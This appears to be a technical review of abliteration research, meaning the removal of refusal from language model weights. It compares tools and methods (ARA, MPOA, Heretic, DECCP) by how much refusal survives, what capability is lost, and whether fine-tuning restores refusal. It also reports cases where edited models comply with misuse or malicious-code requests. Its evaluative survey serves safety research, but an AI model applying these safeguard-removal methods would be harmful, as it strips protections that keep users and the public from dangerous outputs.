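Even if ARA removes refusals that directional edits leave behind, that would not show that refusal occupies many dimensions, because ARA's loss also favours changes that aren't needed to end refusal. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the outputs (1, 3) and (1, −3), harmless prompts produce (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 0.5. Removing (1, 0), a rank-one edit, ends both refusals. But ARA's second term also favours moving the second coordinate to zero, which requires a rank-two update even though that coordinate encodes only the topic. With 49 topic coordinates, the fit could use its full rank of 50 while refusal still depended on one dimension.

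The rank is also an upper limit chosen before the fit, so it doesn't measure how much of the update matters. A singular value decomposition could split a fitted update into components, and adding them back one at a time would show how many are needed to stop refusals. Wang and colleagues measure a comparable count, the steering dimensionality, but the ARA results come from a single rank.

Comparing ARA with directional methods doesn't isolate the effect of rank either because, as Young points out, they also differ in what they optimise and which settings the search can vary. Gemma 4 rescales each matrix's output, which can undo part of a directional edit. But if a harmful output already matches a harmless one, the two still match after rescaling, so ARA could do better on Gemma 4 even if refusal were one-dimensional.

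*WRDO* attributes its gains to how it weights harmful prompts, not to the number of dimensions it removes. Its edit performed about as well as a refusal cone while making only a rank-one change to each matrix. This doesn't prove that refusal is one-dimensional, because the edit can use a different direction in every layer.

A more direct test would be to fit ARA's objective to the same model at several ranks, with the same number of search trials for each. If rank one removed as much refusal as rank 50, the objective would explain ARA's advantage. If only the higher ranks worked, it would be more plausible that the refusal signal has many dimensions, though some of the fitted dimensions might still reflect topic rather than refusal.

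## Fine-tuning after the edit to recover lost capability

The refinements described so far are meant to limit damage during the edit. Developers have also trained the edited model afterwards to repair the damage. The best-known example is NeuralDaredevil-8B, from Maxime Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024). Labonne removed one refusal direction from a model, saw its benchmark scores fall, and recovered most of the loss with a few hours of training. It is much less clear whether the training repaired what the edit had broken.

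### The NeuralDaredevil scores

Labonne started from *Daredevil-8B*, a model made by merging the weights of nine fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. To choose the refusal direction, Labonne read the replies to four harmful instructions, a much cruder test than the one Arditi and colleagues used. The edited model did worse than the original on every benchmark. Labonne then trained it on about 40,000 preference examples. The model card for *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated* gives scores for all three stages on four groups of tests:

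| Version | Average | AGIEval (exam questions) | GPT4All (common sense) | TruthfulQA | BigBench (reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.87 | 44.13 | 73.52 | 59.05 | 46.77 |
| Edited | 55.06 | 43.29 | 73.33 | 57.47 | 46.17 |
| Edited, then trained | 55.87 | 43.73 | 73.60 | 59.36 | 46.80 |

The average returned to its original value, but it had fallen by only 0.81 points. About half of that fall came from TruthfulQA, on which the models of Arditi and colleagues had also scored lower. The AGIEval score recovered about half of its loss, and scores on the other three groups ended slightly above their original values.

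The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on four of the six tests on a separate public leaderboard. It scored 0.14 points lower on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1.74 points lower on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test (71.80% against the original's 73.54%). Labonne reports that GSM8K was the one area that training did not improve, and suggests adding more mathematics to the training data.

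If training did not raise the GSM8K score, the edited model must already have scored at least 71.80%. In that case, the edit lowered the score by at most 1.74 points, and training may have caused part of the shortfall. The gap is about 23 of the test's 1,319 questions and could also be due to chance. According to the documentation of Oumi, an open-source library for training models, the preference data already included at least one set of mathematics examples, so a lack of mathematics is not an obvious explanation for the gap.

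### Why training can make up for a removed component

Labonne used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. For each pair, it minimises

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here π(y₊) and π(y₋) are the probabilities the model gives to the better and the worse reply, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities under a copy frozen at the start of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. At the start, the model and its copy agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 once the bracket reaches 10. Labonne chose DPO because Llama 3 responds badly to supervised fine-tuning, and thought that training the model to imitate more answers would probably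 make it worse.

The frozen copy is normally the model from before this round of training, which here is the edited model, so nothing in the loss pulls the model back towards the original, unedited one.

Fine-tuning can recover an ability lost to abliteration because the edit changes the weights once and doesn't constrain later updates. Suppose that for some harmless prompt, a matrix writes (0, 1) to the residual stream, and a later layer computes x₁ + 2x₂, which gives 2. After abliteration removes the second coordinate, the matrix writes (0, 0) and the later layer computes 0. If fine-tuning trains the layer's output back toward 2, gradient descent can make the matrix write (0, 1) again, which undoes the edit. It can also make the matrix write (2, 0), which gives 2 without using the removed direction.

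Earlier research suggests that preference training often teaches a model to bypass a capability without removing it. Young cites a study in which a model trained with DPO to be less toxic kept its toxic capability but learned to bypass it.

### Repair or ordinary improvement

Preference training usually improves a chat model whether or not it has been damaged. In Labonne's other experiment with the same data, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 51.34 on the same four groups of tests, and a version that another developer had abliterated averaged 51.21. Training raised the abliterated version's average to 52.26, according to the model card for *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-dpomix*. The edit had lowered the average by 0.13 points and training raised it by 1.05, so most of the gain cannot have been repair.

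The same could be true of NeuralDaredevil. Finding out would require giving the unedited model identical training and comparing the two gains:

repair = (edited and trained − edited) − (unedited and trained − unedited)

Training raised the edited model's score by 0.81 points. If it would also have raised the unedited Daredevil-8B by 0.81 points, it repaired none of the damage from the edit, and the edited model is still as far behind as before. If it would not have improved the unedited model at all, the repair is complete. Labonne reports no scores for an unedited Daredevil-8B with this training, so both remain possible. Daredevil-8B was already a blend of heavily tuned models and may have had less room to improve than Llama 3 8B Instruct, which would make repair the more likely explanation.

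TruthfulQA accounted for more than half of the recovery, but one of the preference datasets, truthy-dpo, appears to target truthfulness. Training on that subject could raise the TruthfulQA score without restoring anything the edit removed.

A proper control would fine-tune the edited and unedited models on the same examples for the same number of steps, repeat each run with several random seeds, and use tests that don't resemble the training data. It would also measure residual refusal at every stage, because fine-tuning might recover capability by restoring the refusal direction. That would undo the edit, and benchmark scores alone would not show it. Labonne describes the final model as uncensored but gives no refusal rate.

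No published experiment seems to apply this control to capability after abliteration. The nearest evidence comes from *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026), which studied five small models with artificial damage unrelated to refusal. Training a low-rank update, which is also how Labonne applied DPO, did not bring the weights closer to the originals. On a scale where 0 is exact restoration and 1 is the damaged model, the five models ended between 1.01 and 1.40.

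Behaviour did not always recover either. SmolLM2 had a perplexity of 66 before the damage and 184 after training, while direct changes to the damaged weights brought it back to 66. For Pythia, direct repair brought perplexity to 202, close to the original 194, and training afterwards raised it to 343. The damage may have been much more severe than any that abliteration causes, but the results show that further training can add damage as well as remove it. After abliteration, anyone who kept the original weights could restore them exactly, but this would also restore refusal.

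### The return of refusal

Fine-tuning meant only to restore general ability may also teach the model to refuse again, because many training sets consist of answers written by models that sometimes refuse.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the control that the NeuralDaredevil case lacks, but measured refusal and ran no capability benchmarks. The researchers abliterated five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights in one of two ways.

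The first was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of answers by OpenAI's models. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 examples. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which each model wrote its own replies and a separate reward model scored them. They also gave the unedited models the same supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that each version refused:

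| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the average refusal rate of the edited models from 6% to 61%, although nobody had chosen the data to increase refusals. Glass and colleagues calculate that the edit lost 69% of its effect on average.

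Fine-tuning raised the edited SOLAR's refusal rate to 62%, but the same training raised the unedited control to 79%, so the edit was still suppressing some refusals. Glass and colleagues count this as a complete reversal because 62% is slightly above SOLAR's original 60%. Across the five models, edited versions refused 84 points less than unedited ones before the training and 33 points less after it.

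RLHF brought back almost no refusals. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model produces, and the edited models produced few refusals to strengthen. But the RLHF runs also used different data and a learning rate ten times lower, so Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. Chance is an unlikely cause, since five repetitions of RLHF on Qwen3-14B all gave refusal rates between 13% and 16%.

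The refusals in OpenOrca are the most obvious explanation for why refusal returns under supervised fine-tuning. To test this, Glass and colleagues also edited the models to give shorter answers, a change that the training data did little to reverse. These edits kept 73% of their effect on average after the same training, compared with 31% for abliteration.

However, the models varied widely around this average. The shortening survived fully in the three Llama models, almost vanished in Qwen3-14B and disappeared in SOLAR. Qwen's answers were already so short that a change of about ten tokens looks like a large reversal, but SOLAR's went from 72 tokens back to 128. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore reverse an edit in at least some models, even without many examples that directly oppose it. Glass and colleagues leave to future work the experiment of varying the share of refusals in the training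 data, which would show how much those refusals matter.

We can't tell from NeuralDaredevil whether fine-tuning on purely general data brings refusal back, because one of its preference datasets concerned toxic requests and may have affected the result. Glass and colleagues did not test DPO or low-rank training.

### The edit stays in the weights

Refusal returned without the training undoing the edit. To show this, Glass and colleagues compared the change that the edit had made to the weights, E, with the change that training made afterwards, U:

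reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If E is (−2, 0) and U is (0.02, 3), the reversal is 0.04/4, or 1%, even though U is the larger change. The reversal was at most 0.79% in all 20 training runs, including those on models with shortened answers.

Fine-tuning changed the matrices' output along the removed direction about 2.9 times as much as their output along a random direction. But in the fully edited Llama models, the new output along the removed direction responded to almost entirely different inputs from the original output, with a cosine similarity of 0.071 between the two patterns.

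Glass and colleagues conclude that the models route refusal around the edit, like the matrix that learns to write (2, 0). This is likely but unproven. A small change to the weights can have a large effect if it responds mainly to harmful prompts, so some of the recovered refusal may still use the old direction. Removing that direction a second time would test this. Glass and colleagues expect this would no longer stop the refusals, but they did not try it. They also measured only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and training may have changed what those matrices receive from the rest of the model.

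Finding the edit still in the weights is therefore weak evidence about whether a model refuses, and probably about its capability too. If training restores an ability through a new mechanism, the model may do well on prompts like those it trained on but worse on others that had depended on the old mechanism.

### Whether better edits make training unnecessary

In *Projected Abliteration*, Lai cites Labonne's benchmark losses as a reason to make the edit more selective, which would avoid the damage instead of repairing it. Gemma 3 later scored higher on NatInt after Lai's norm-preserving edit than before it, with no reported training after the edit.

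But the standard edit had left NatInt almost unchanged, so the measure can't show that norm preservation has replaced fine-tuning. Lai doesn't seem to think it has, and still calls fine-tuning a "well-established way to smooth over damage" in a comment under *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration*.

A norm-preserving edit can still do some damage, since projection protects only the average of the harmless prompts. The amount of damage varies widely between tools and tests. To check whether fine-tuning is still needed, researchers could apply a standard edit and a norm-preserving edit to separate copies of one model, leaving the same residual refusal in each, and then fine-tune both copies and the unedited model. If fine-tuning helped the norm-preserving version no more than the unedited one, it would be unnecessary after that edit on those tests.

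Good benchmark results would not show changes like the shift in share-price predictions that Fafuła found, and general preference data contains little that would correct them.

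## Four tools on sixteen models: what the edits damage

The damage from abliteration depends on both the tool and the model. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tried four public tools on sixteen chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tools were Heretic, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's abliterator. Heretic tested 50 versions of each edit. Young calls DECCP and ErisForge single-pass tools because they edit a model once with default settings.

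The figure of sixteen models mostly refers to whether the tools ran. Heretic ran on all sixteen, DECCP on eleven, ErisForge on nine and FailSpy's tool on five, though Young did not try every combination. Refusal counts and first-token KL divergence cover only Heretic's edits of eight models. Only three models have benchmark scores from before and after editing, and FailSpy's tool has no benchmark scores.

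### Divergence under automated search

| Model edited with Heretic | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.210 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 1.646 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 54 | 1.605 |

The divergence was 38 times as large for Qwen2.5-7B as for DeepSeek-7B. Young reports a correlation of 0.87 between refusals and divergence, which suggests that the edit disturbs resistant models more. But the correlation depends on the last two models in the table and falls to about 0.3 without them.

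The refusal counts are also unreliable. Young's list of refusal phrases included words like "illegal", so a model that gave a warning and then answered could count as refusing. Phrase matching labeled 72.2% of 900 replies from six edited models as non-refusals, while a trained classifier labeled 95.7% that way. For Qwen2.5-7B the two figures were 50% and 100%, so many of its 42 refusals may have been answers with disclaimers.

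Judging by the repeated searches in Young's later study, two separately edited models would have to differ by about 26 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The differences among the five models with 16 to 25 refusals may therefore well be due to chance.

Zephyr's low count is hard to interpret because Young gives no refusal rates from before the edits, and the model may have refused little to begin with. Its developers used preference training without trying to make it safe, and Young suggests that this kind of training is especially easy to undo.

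### Grade-school mathematics

The largest benchmark changes came on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. The table gives the original scores and the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
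| Mean | | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

Yi-1.5-9B had both the largest drop and the largest gain. Heretic's edit lowered its score by 18.81 points, or about 248 of the test's 1,319 questions. After DECCP's edit, its score rose by 1.51 points, or about 20 questions.

Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 1.8 points for the difference between two scores and about 1.1 for an average of three such differences. The true values are probably somewhat smaller, because the edited and original models answered the same questions. The single-pass tools' average losses of 0.13 and 0.28 points are far smaller than the 1.1-point standard error. DECCP's gain on Yi could also be noise, but Heretic's loss on the same model is about ten standard errors.

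The averages on the other two benchmarks changed less. Models edited with Heretic lost an average of 0.78 points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 0.56 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The average losses were 0.61 and 0.25 points with DECCP, and 0.12 and 0.08 with ErisForge.

Young gives no comparable refusal rates for the single-pass tools, so we can't conclude from their scores that they are safer. An edit that hardly changed the model would also preserve its scores, and ErisForge's results are so close to the originals that its edits may have changed little. A fair comparison would adjust each tool until the edited models refused equally often, as Young recommends for future work. Young also ran each tool only once per model, so another Heretic search might have found a much less damaging edit of Yi.

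### Why multi-step arithmetic is a sensitive test

A GSM8K problem takes several steps, and an error in any one usually makes the final answer wrong. If a problem has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability pⁿ. Assuming five steps, Yi's original score of 70.89% corresponds to a p of about 0.934, and its score of 52.08% after Heretic's edit corresponds to about 0.878. A drop of less than 6 points in per-step accuracy is therefore enough to lower the score by almost 19 points.

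Small disturbances show up less on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU the model only has to favour the right option over three others, which it can do even if the edit has somewhat lowered its confidence. On GSM8K it has to write out the working, and each step builds on the earlier ones, so a small error can carry through to the answer.

Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share internal representations. General damage could also explain the results, because it would show up first in long calculations. If removing refusal inevitably damaged Yi's arithmetic, DECCP's edit should have damaged it too, unless it removed much less refusal. Formatting could also account for part of the loss, since Young scored only the final answer and required it in an exact form. A model that reasoned correctly but ended its reply differently would have been marked wrong.

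First-token divergence predicted these losses poorly. DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence but lost 4.47 points, while Mistral-7B had about seven times as much divergence and lost 0.15 points.

### Changes in judgement

In Fafuła's share-price experiment, the edited models were more optimistic whether the market fell or rose that week. This optimism did not make them skilful, since none of the models beat simply holding the shares.

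The edited models also differed in how they expressed doubt and how far ahead they predicted. Each model had to write one sentence arguing against its own prediction. In these sentences, the edited Gemma used 2.7 words of doubt per 100 words, down from 3.7, and the edited Qwen used 1.3, down from 3.5. Both edited models used more concessions, such as "although". The original Qwen chose a one-week horizon for about 95% of its predictions, compared with about 55% for the edited version. Fafuła settled on the list of doubt words after collecting the data, so the drop in doubt words is a more tentative result than the rise in optimism, which Fafuła had predicted in advance.

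The edited models still made consistent predictions. When Fafuła repeated each prediction five times, every model gave the same direction all five times in at least 91% of cases. The edited Qwen also followed the required format as well as the original did, so an instruction-following test would have shown no problem.

Differences between an original model and an edited one from the internet can have causes other than abliteration. The edited Gemma that Fafuła tested came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model, and it garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed with different software, and the clean experiment overturned its conclusion.

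Fafuła also suggests that the edited models may have become more agreeable in general, not more optimistic about shares. A study of political statements gives some support to this.

### Political bias that survives

Many people choose abliterated models because they expect them to be uncensored. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested this expectation with questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko compared two heavily compressed models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with abliterated versions made by others. Each model judged pairs of opposing statements in English, Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China).

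The score for a pair is

d = P(yes | Taiwan's position) − P(yes | Beijing's position)

and Ko averaged it over all the pairs. A model that always sided with Taiwan's constitutional position would score +1, and one that always sided with Beijing's would score −1. If a model says yes to the two statements with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, it scores 0.5. If an edit raises both probabilities by 0.1, the score is still 0.5, so a general tendency to agree has little effect on it.

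The original Bolt scored 0.58 on sovereignty questions in Traditional characters and 0.05 on identically worded questions in Simplified ones. It agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with probability 0.06 in Traditional and 0.91 in Simplified. Abliteration changed Bolt's scores by at most 0.06. It mainly made the model agree more often with statements on both sides, which fits Fafuła's suggestion about agreeableness, though this is only one model.

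Bolt is a limited test of ordinary abliteration, because its edit changed the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write to it:

W' = W − λ (W r̂) r̂ᵀ

With λ = 1, the part of the input along r̂ no longer affects the matrix's output, but it stays in the stream and can still affect the output of other matrices. Low-precision storage also reduced the removal to about half of what was intended in 28 of the matrices.

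Qwen, which received the usual kind of edit, changed more. It no longer refused any questions about 1989, and its scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34. But it still agreed in all three scripts that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic and used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989. A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect, raising the edited model's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97.

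The difference between scripts probably comes from the training text. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. Removing a direction estimated from harmful and harmless requests gives a model no new information about Taiwan, so there is little reason to expect it to correct this bias. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scale reflects a view of what counts as correct. This matters less for the comparison before and after editing, because it used the same statements.

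Removing refusals can also expose a bias that they had hidden. In *Silenced Biases* (2025), a 13-billion-parameter model refused over 82% of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. When the researchers steered its activations to suppress refusal, it gave clearly stereotyped answers.

### Willingness and competence

A model that agrees to a task may still be unable to do it. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separated the two by asking code models to add a specified security flaw to safe programs, as a way of making training data for flaw detectors. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 20 longer web applications and 50 short pieces of code, and ran each test three times. Each cell gives the result for the longer programs first:

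| Model | Refused before edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7 billion | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
| 14 billion | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

After the edit, all three models refused almost nothing. The smallest did no better than before, because refusal hadn't been limiting it. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. The largest went from refusing every request to succeeding on nearly every program, so anyone who tested only the original would have badly underestimated its ability.

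The smallest model performed worse than the other two. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models performed about equally well, presumably because both were capable of the task. These larger models also received a more extensive edit, but that can't explain why the smallest one failed on programs it did attempt.

Over 93% of the code from the edited models was syntactically valid, but a program can parse and still do the wrong thing. The KL divergences were between 1.39 and 1.57, which Young would count as a significant shift. Their similarity shows only that the edits disturbed the three models by similar amounts, though Carleo and colleagues take it as a sign that capability survived.

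*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from removing refusal. Isaac and Gervais gave three small Qwen2.5 models authorised defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, along with ten misuse requests outside that scope. They removed the refusal direction while the models ran, without editing the weights. The average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, while unsafe compliance with the misuse requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

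The small gain is about what one would expect, because the original models refused only 17% of the security tasks. If refusals scored zero, the tasks they attempted must have averaged about 0.55. Removing the direction lowered refusals to 11%, which would raise the overall score to 0.49 if the quality of work stayed the same. The models became slightly more willing to attempt the tasks but showed no sign of greater competence. The drop in refusals may not even have been specific to the refusal direction, since removing a random direction lowered them by the same amount.

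The rise in unsafe compliance is harder to dismiss, because removing a random direction left it at 0.10. But it is based on only 30 replies, of which a rule-based scorer judged about 3 unsafe before the edit and about 14 after. Removing four directions together gave a security score of 0.51 and left unsafe compliance at 0.10, so the two measures don't have to rise together. In an earlier pilot with fewer prompts, removing the single direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models.

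Training on security tasks raised the average score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. This suggests the models mostly lacked skill, though the training may also have taught them to give the kind of answer that scored well.

The newest comparison, by Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, used agents that work through security tasks with tools. They tested DeepSeek and GLM models on two benchmarks, against abliterated versions made by others:

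| Model and benchmark | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 17 of 78 | 14 of 78 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 17 of 120 | 19 of 120 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 23 of 78 | 23 of 78 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 22 of 120 | 36 of 120 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant after correction for four comparisons, and it would have lost significance if one result had changed. When outside providers ran GLM models on the same 120 tasks, the original solved 69 and the abliterated version 56. The providers used different software and possibly different edited weights, so this reversal doesn't refute the first result, but it makes a general advantage for abliterated models unlikely.

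Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked for refusals that could explain the gains. Automated reviewers found none in excerpts from 650 runs of the original models, including the 41 that failed where the abliterated version succeeded. The reviewers may have missed some, because the excerpts were thin and, for 296 runs, contained none of the model's prose. But many of the failed runs had used up their allotted steps.

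### The jailbreak tax

Carleo's larger models seemed to lose little when they stopped refusing. Other ways of getting past refusal can be far more costly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with harmless questions whose answers they knew, because the quality of a dangerous answer is hard to grade. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, used eight attacks to make them answer, and checked whether the answers were correct. The tax is

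(a₀ − a₁) / a₀

where a₀ is the original model's accuracy and a₁ is the accuracy of the answers obtained by the attack. If the original gets 90% right and the attacked model gets 45% of its answers right, the tax is 50%, even if the attack makes the model answer only one question in ten.

The tax reached 92% in mathematics for an attack that uses another model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. It was almost zero when refusal was removed by fine-tuning or when the model was shown many examples of compliance. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes, so the loss comes from the method of attack rather than the absence of refusal. The tax was no smaller for larger models.

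The eight attacks did not include abliteration. Abliteration leaves the user's question unchanged, which removes one obvious cause of lost accuracy, but it alters the model for every later question. The same formula, applied to Yi's mathematics scores, gives a loss of 26.5% with Heretic and a small gain with DECCP. The model had no reason to refuse these ordinary problems, so the loss affects every user of the edited model.

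In one of the study's tests, Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. They kept only problems the model could solve in an equally odd but harmless version, such as one about unicorns. Attacks on this set reduced accuracy by up to 26%. The test would suit abliteration well because an open model's refusals of such problems should lie closer to the usual refusal direction than refusals it was trained to give to ordinary mathematics.

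### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence on abliteration's side effects. The study removed refusal from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, either by fine-tuning them or by abliterating one refusal direction from their weights. A judge model then rated their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The abliterated Llama models scored about the same as the originals, while the fine-tuned ones typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower.

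This agrees with Young's results for single-pass tools and doesn't conflict with the damage to Yi. A trivia question usually needs one fact and a short answer, so errors have little chance to accumulate. Dombrowski and colleagues also rejected directions whose removal changed the output on harmless prompts. Their comparison shows that abliteration can do less harm than fine-tuning on a few examples, but a trivia test can't show that reasoning survived.

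They used the edited models to estimate a "safety gap", the increase in dangerous capability once refusal is gone. Their estimate of dangerous capability is

compliance with dangerous requests × accuracy on related knowledge questions

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 85% in the largest. If removing refusal raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both models, the gap would be 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50 for the smallest and 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77 for the largest. The measured gap also grew with size, because the larger models were more accurate and their original versions still refused most requests. The largest model's result comes from fine-tuning alone, because the researchers could not abliterate it on their hardware.

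Multiplying compliance rate by accuracy treats willingness and competence as separate quantities, which is better than counting refusals alone. But this assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for them. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate the danger. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random and complied 95% of the time would still score about 0.24.

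## Five pairs of older and newer models: how much refusal survives

Weidmann introduced arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) with the claim that directional edits work on older models but fail on the latest ones. In November 2026, Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer, by editing both models and comparing how much refusal survived. The newer model kept far more refusal after directional edits in one pair, but the difference was smaller or depended on the method in the other four.

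### The comparison

In the four main pairs, Qwen3.8-27B follows Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-4-31B follows Gemma-2-27B, Olmo-3.1-32B follows OLMo-2-32B, and Mistral Small 3.2 follows Mistral Small 2409. These models have 22 to 32 billion parameters. The fifth pair is two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

Young edited every model with difference in means, MPOA, a version of Piras and colleagues' self-organising map, and ARA. The first three remove estimated directions, while ARA fits a low-rank update. Young also applied the J-space edit to the two small models. Each method had a limit of 0.1 on first-token KL divergence and the same 100 search trials per model, so none could do better through longer tuning. But 100 trials may not serve all methods equally well, because the search had to set 6 numbers for ARA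 and 11 for the map-based method.

Young then tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts: 772 from four public collections and 200 requests for malicious code from a collection Young compiled. Only 44 closely resembled prompts in the dataset used in the search, and leaving them out changed no result by more than 1.9 percentage points. Each model wrote one reply to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, with reasoning switched off. Young used the automatic judge WildGuard to label which replies were refusals.

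### Results for the main pairs

Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused by the older model, then by the newer one:

| Pair | Original | Difference in means | MPOA | Map-based | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
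| Mistral Small | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |

None of the four main pairs fits Young's prediction that the newer model would keep more refusal with every method. Averaged over the three directional methods, the newer model kept 36.9 points more refusal than the older one in the OLMo pair, 10.7 more in Qwen and 4.7 more in Gemma, but 1.2 less in Mistral Small. With ARA, the newer Qwen kept 34.4 points more and the newer Gemma 26.0 less, while refusal hardly changed between the older and newer models in the other two pairs.

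The method mattered at least as much as the age of the model. On Qwen2.5-32B, MPOA left 3.9% of refusals and difference in means left 47.4%, although both remove a single direction and had the same search budget. MPOA beat difference in means on all eight models in the table, usually by a wide margin. These results are better evidence for Lai's refinements than the leaderboard scores, though they don't separate the effect of projection from that of norm preservation.

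The failure of difference in means on Gemma-4-31B is harder to explain. Lai had found very large values in a few coordinates of Gemma 3's activations, and similar values could have distorted the estimate for this model, since Young did not clip them. This could also explain why MPOA and the map-based method worked better, since both subtract the direction of the harmless mean, which can remove most of such an outlier. But Young did not measure the activations, so the cause remains unknown.

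### The OLMo pair

The largest change in the study came from MPOA on the OLMo models. After MPOA, OLMo-2-32B still refused about 35 of the 972 prompts (3.6%), while Olmo-3.1-32B refused about 632 (65.0%). The original models refused almost equally often, so their starting refusal rates cannot explain the gap. ARA worked slightly better on the newer model. Weidmann's claim predicts this difference between the methods.

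One possible explanation is that Olmo-3.1's training data had more varied refusals, which might have spread refusal across more directions. Labunets found that training a small OLMo 2 model on refusals with more varied openings made removing one direction less effective. The map-based method, which can remove four directions, also left less refusal on Olmo-3.1 than either single-direction method. However, repeated searches can produce differences as large as the 23-point gap between it and MPOA, and Young did not measure how many directions refusal occupied.

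A poor search could also explain part of the 65.0%. The edit that Young selected for Olmo-3.1 was one of the 30 random trials that start every search, so the 70 guided trials found nothing better. None of the 100 trials exceeded the divergence limit, so the search did not test more damaging edits. However, the trials that removed the direction most strongly left at least as many refusals as the selected one.

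Refusal can be removed from Olmo-3.1. Young also tested a version that someone else had edited and published, and it refused only 0.7% of the prompts. The OLMo result therefore shows only what particular methods achieved within a fixed budget.

### Models that refused more to begin with

A newer model can keep more refusal after an edit simply because it refused more beforehand. In the Mistral Small pair, the newer model refused 17.9 points more than the older one before editing, but the edited versions refused about equally often, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. In the Qwen pair, the newer model refused 13.1 points more before editing, slightly more than the average difference that remained after directional edits.

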